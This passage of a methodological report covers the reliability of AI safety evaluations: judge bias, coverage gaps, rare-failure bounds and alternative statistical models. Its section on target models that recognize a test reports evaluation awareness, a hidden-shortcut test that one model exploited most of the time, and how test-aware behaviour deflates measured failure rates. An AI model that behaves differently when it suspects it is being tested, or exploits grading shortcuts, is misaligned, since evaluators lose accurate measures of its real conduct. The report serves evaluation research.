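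The report should also include changes of plan. Singh and colleagues preregistered 99 tests based on a mixed-effects model. Many scores were at the bottom of the scale, so they switched to a different test. This increased the number of tests to 160, and they recorded both the change and the reason. Another team can use the transcripts and scores they released to add the missing interaction between persona and target model and recalculate how many personas the next version needs.

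## What can a reliability figure fail to show?

A reliability figure can't show an error that stays the same whichever scenario, simulated user or judge the evaluator chooses. It can also mislead when almost every conversation is safe, or when the data don't fit the statistical model.

### Errors that every judge shares

In Kishore's simulated ratings of learners' requests, the average over four wordings and three judges had an Eρ² of .93. It also passed the usual comparisons with human raters. It correlated at .88 with the average human score, the two means differed by .01 of a standard deviation, and it agreed with individual raters slightly better than the raters agreed with each other.

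However, Kishore had built a bias into the data that none of the agreement checks detected. For each standard deviation of length (about 9.5 words), the judges' scores rose .23 of a point more than the human raters' scores did.

To see why, suppose that a judge's expected score for a text is the text's quality, q, plus b times its length in standard deviations, L. If all the judges have the same b, the length term is part of the universe score. The variance that counts as signal is then

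σ²(q) + b² + 2b × Cov(q, L)

The human ratings give a quality variance of .871 and a covariance between quality and length of about .38. With b = .23, the formula predicts that the judges' scores will have a universe-score variance of .871 + .053 + .175, or about 1.10. The actual figure was 1.089, so length bias explains nearly all of the increase over .871. With the same error variance of .386 for a single rating, a universe-score variance of .871 would give an Eρ² of .69, while 1.089 gives .74, so the bias made the scores look more reliable. A shared bias can lower the coefficient only if the judges reward something that good replies tend to lack.

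If one target model's replies were two standard deviations longer than those of an equally good model, the same bias would put it .46 of a point ahead. The lead would appear with every scenario and every judge, so a G study would count it as a real difference between the models.

Real judges can also be consistent about the wrong thing. Choi and colleagues tested seven models as judges of generated images. The models' scores had reliabilities of .80 to .96, but their correlations with human ratings were close to zero, compared with .2 to .5 for judges of text.

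### Human grades and tests for bias

An evaluator can detect a length bias by subtracting the human score from the judges' score for each text and regressing the difference on length. With as much scatter as in Kishore's data, a little over 30 human-rated texts would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias. Detecting a bias half as large would require about four times as many texts.

This test finds only the biases that the evaluator thinks to look for. In a test of chatbots, these might include warmth, disclaimers and formulaic politeness as well as length. The test also measures only how much more a feature raises the judges' scores than human raters' scores, so it misses any bias that the human raters share. If the judges use more of the scale than the human raters, the difference between their scores will correlate with anything related to quality. Kishore's solution is to include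 the human score in the regression.

Evaluators can test for some biases without human grades. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends showing a judge the same two replies in both orders, because a judge that favours the first position will then choose a different reply each time. An evaluator can also pad a reply with sentences that add no information and check whether its grade rises.

Human grades can also correct an average. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against running statistics directly on raw judge scores and offers corrections that use prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, this method averages the judge's scores over all N conversations, then adds the average difference between human and judge scores on the n conversations that people also graded. The error variance is roughly

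σ²(judge score)/N + σ²(human − judge)/n

If the two standard deviations are .5 and .6, the judge grades 2,000 conversations, and people grade 100 of them, then the standard error is .061. Having the judge grade ten times as many would lower it only to .060, because the precision depends almost entirely on the human-graded sample. If the target models differ in a feature that biases the judge, such as length, each model needs its own human-graded sample.

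### Missing content and unrealistic users

A benchmark can give precise results but cover too narrow a range of situations. Messing gives the example of a toxicity test that leaves out coded hate speech, which would produce "precise and incomplete estimates". Survey researchers call this coverage error. Resampling the scenarios can't reveal it because the missing kind of scenario is never in the sample. Stanford AIMS Lab therefore recommends defining what the benchmark should measure, and listing the subtopics, before writing any items.

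It also recommends measuring each trait in more than one way. For example, an evaluator could measure sycophancy and empathy in both scripted and live conversations. The two sycophancy scores should correlate more strongly with each other than the sycophancy and empathy scores from the same format do. If they don't, the format is probably influencing the scores more than the trait is.

Simulated users raise the same problem. If they are all more patient and articulate than real people, their scores can agree closely and still be wrong.

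### Target models that recognize a test

A target model may also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, which the model doesn't always put into words. Claude Sonnet 5 voices such awareness significantly more often than earlier models, according to its system card.

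OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on the same behaviour, which it calls metagaming. A critical post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, discusses a test in which OpenAI hid a shortcut in the software around some difficult problems. GPT-6 Astra never tried to exploit it, while another OpenAI model, Sol, tried most of the time. But in at least half of its runs, Astra reasoned about how it would be graded.

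This reasoning doesn't prove that Astra would have cheated without it. Astra also didn't take the shortcut in the runs without visible reasoning about grading, which is some evidence that its restraint did not depend on expecting to be graded. That evidence is weak if models can recognize a test without saying so. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that seeing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider the result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

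A model's ability to recognize tests could have a large effect on its score. Suppose two models each fail in 4 percent of ordinary conversations but never when they recognize a test. If one recognizes 90 percent of test conversations and the other 50 percent, their measured failure rates will be 0.4 percent and 2 percent. More conversations would only make this false difference look more certain. The problem may be worse in long scripted conversations, because each turn gives the target model another clue that it is being tested. One check is to make the scenarios more realistic in steps and see whether the failure rate rises.

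### When no conversation fails

The variance of a yes-or-no score depends on its mean. If a model fails with probability p, the variance of one result is p(1 − p), which is .25 at a failure rate of 50 percent but only .0099 at 1 percent. A variance component estimated from a model that often fails is therefore a poor guide to the variance for a model that rarely fails. In Messing's AILuminate data, the variance between repeated gradings ranged from .001 for specialized advice to .033 for sex crimes.

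With no failures at all, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator had proved the model perfectly safe. A better approach is to ask how high the failure rate could be. The chance that n independent conversations all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance .05:

p = 1 − .05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model has no failures in n conversations, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of .05, which is almost exactly −3. With 300 conversations, the bound is 1 percent. A model that fails once in 100 conversations would still show no failures in 300 about 5 percent of the time. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 conversations without a failure. The bound also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If the judge catches 80 percent, the bound for 300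 conversations rises to 3/(.8 × 300), or 1.25 percent.

Repeated conversations on one scenario provide less evidence than conversations on different scenarios, because a model may be vulnerable only in certain situations. Suppose it fails half of its conversations on scenarios where it is vulnerable and none on the others. The table shows the upper bound on its overall failure rate after 300 conversations without a failure.

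| Scenarios | Conversations on each | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3 | 1.7% |
| 30 | 10 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 30 | 12.9% |

Ten conversations per scenario will almost certainly expose any vulnerable scenario among the 30 tested. But those 30 could include no vulnerable scenarios even if 9 percent of all scenarios were vulnerable. A set of scenarios built from one template can also miss vulnerable ones.

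### Low coefficients among safe models

A reliability coefficient compares measurement error with the differences between models, so it can be low simply because the models are alike. Suppose four models have true failure rates of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 percent, and each is tested in 1,000 independent conversations. The standard error of each measured rate is about 0.3 percentage points, but the coefficient is only .25. Four other models with rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, tested the same way, would have a coefficient of .99, although their standard errors would be about four times as large.

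The low coefficient correctly indicates that the test can't rank the safe models, but it doesn't mean that their scores are imprecise. If the safety limit were 2 percent, 1,000 conversations would usually be enough to show that even the worst of the four models was below it.

Ranking safe models takes many conversations. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a model that fails 1 percent of the time from one that fails 0.5 percent of the time, an evaluation needs about 4,700 conversations with each model. For failure rates of 50 and 25 percent, it needs about 55. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends choosing items whose difficulty matches the models being compared. Harder scenarios would distinguish safe models with fewer conversations but, like Anand's screened questions, would be suitable only for ranking.

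### Assumptions behind the variance components

The formulas treat grades as equally spaced, so a change from 0 to 1 counts the same as a change from 2 to 3. Stanford AIMS Lab considers this usually defensible for scales with at least five roughly even categories. The CoMPASS scale has four categories, and more than half of the main judge's grades were 0. In such cases, Kishore recommends checking the results against an ordinal model.

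The formulas also assume that effects add together. Suppose a hard scenario multiplies every model's odds of failure by six. A model that fails 10 percent of the time on an easy scenario fails 40 percent of the time on the hard one, while a model that fails 1 percent of the time on the easy scenario rises to only 5.7 percent. A G study of the percentages would show an interaction between model and scenario, although the scenario has the same effect on both models' odds.

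Another assumption is that the effects are independent. Correlated turns and judges that make the same mistakes both violate it. Moderate violations may be tolerable, since four kinds of violation each caused a bias of at most 9 percent in Messing's simulations.

Having few levels of a facet can be a bigger problem. In Kishore's example, the estimate for judge severity is .077, with an interval from .020 to 4.136. The table shows what that interval means for the design with four wordings, three judges and one run, and how many judges would reduce severity's contribution to the standard error to .1 of a point.

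| Severity variance | Eρ² | Φ | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| .020 | .93 | .92 | 2 |
| .077 | .93 | .90 | 8 |
| 4.136 | .93 | .43 | 414 |

The ranking is unaffected, but these data can't determine how many judges an absolute score needs. The upper end of the estimated range for variation between judges is hardly credible, because it implies that judges typically differ from their overall mean by two points on a scale from 0 to 5, while these three judges' averages ranged only from 2.41 to 2.97. An evaluator can use that kind of outside knowledge only with a method that can incorporate it.

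### Alternative statistical models

A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) suits yes-or-no results. It adds up the effects on the log-odds of failure instead of the failure rate:

log[p/(1 − p)] = μ + model + scenario + model × scenario

The variance then changes with the failure rate, as it should. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an announcement, *New Report*, summarizing NIST AI 800-3, which applies this method to 22 language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) gave accuracy estimates similar to simple averages, but narrower intervals for claims about a wider population of questions. The GLMM requires more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check.

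The method can also inform the design. NIST found two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83 percent. Results varied more between questions on the task about simple tables, while models were less consistent on the same question when judging whether arguments are valid. The table task would therefore benefit more than the argument task from new questions, and less from repeated runs.

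But switching to log-odds may not change the main advice. When Messing reanalysed the MMLU data this way, differences between questions were still the largest component, at 71.4 percent.

A GLMM on its own can't give a useful estimate for a model that never fails in testing, because the best-fitting log-odds of failure are infinitely low. A hierarchical Bayesian model can, because it starts from a prior distribution, which assigns a plausibility to each value before the data are taken into account. It also uses partial pooling, which moves estimates for groups with little data towards the overall average. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models, designed to work even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

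The evaluator has to choose the priors, run a sampling algorithm and check that it has converged. When a factor has few levels, the prior can largely determine the answer. Luettgau and colleagues, for example, compared a model's accuracy on coding (47 percent) and reasoning (84 percent). Their prior put 95 percent of its weight on between-domain standard deviations below .2 in log-odds, although the two estimates are 1.8 apart. About 8,000 answers were enough to override the prior, but three judges might not be. Evaluators should therefore repeat the analysis with a wider prior.

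The paper's rule for declaring two models equivalent requires one model's interval to lie entirely inside the other's. This rule needs care, because an interval can be wide enough to contain the other simply because there is little data. It is safer to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check whether the interval for the difference stays within that limit. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach for comparing judge models with people.

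Their paper uses simulated data to demonstrate ordinal models, which estimate the cutpoints between grades instead of assuming that the grades are equally spaced. The same analysis can include the length of a reply, or an interaction between judge and target model that would reveal self-preference. The results are on an abstract scale, so the evaluator has to convert them into predicted grades to see whether an effect matters. Calculating reliability from these models also takes extra work.

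Item response theory, which Choi and colleagues used to model judges' thresholds, also has a many-facet Rasch version. It models the choice between neighbouring grades k − 1 and k as

log[P(k)/P(k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τₖ

where θ is the quality of the reply, δ the difficulty of the question on the rubric, α the judge's severity and τₖ the threshold for grade k. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits a model of this kind separately to human and language-model ratings of summaries. It can adjust scores for severity when different judges grade different conversations, provided that the judges overlap enough to compare them.

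Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used Rasch models to study how nine language models rated social media comments for hate speech. The raters agreed fairly well on the question about violence (a Krippendorff's alpha of .758), but the thresholds between grades were out of order. In a Rasch model, this means that at least one middle grade was never the most likely choice, which an agreement figure would not have revealed. Merging grades can solve the problem, as the dataset's creators had already done for human ratings on some questions.

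Sachdeva and Boudol also compared 33 models with human raters and found that more capable models tended to have a higher threshold for marking a comment as hateful (a correlation of .52). Newer judges may therefore differ from older ones in a consistent direction, so an evaluator who treats judges as random draws from one population could underestimate how much replacing a judge changes the results.

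Kishore notes that Rasch models don't directly project how many raters a design needs, and that they can fit poorly when judges give almost identical grades every time. The table compares the alternatives.

| Model | What it repairs | Main cost | Effect on the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLMM | Variance that depends on the failure rate | More assumptions; fails without any failures | Changes sample sizes, especially for rare failures |
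| Hierarchical Bayesian | Little data or few levels | Priors and convergence checks | Gives a range of plausible designs |
| Ordinal | Uneven grades; can include suspected biases | Results need converting back into grades | May change the advice if most grades are at one end |
| Many-facet Rasch | Differences in severity; faulty rating scales | Needs overlapping judges; no direct projection | May call for a new rubric or fewer grades |

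None of these models can detect a bias that all judges share unless the evaluator supplies human grades or a measure of the suspected cause. Without either, a Rasch model would include the length bias in Kishore's example in θ, just as the G study included it in the universe score.
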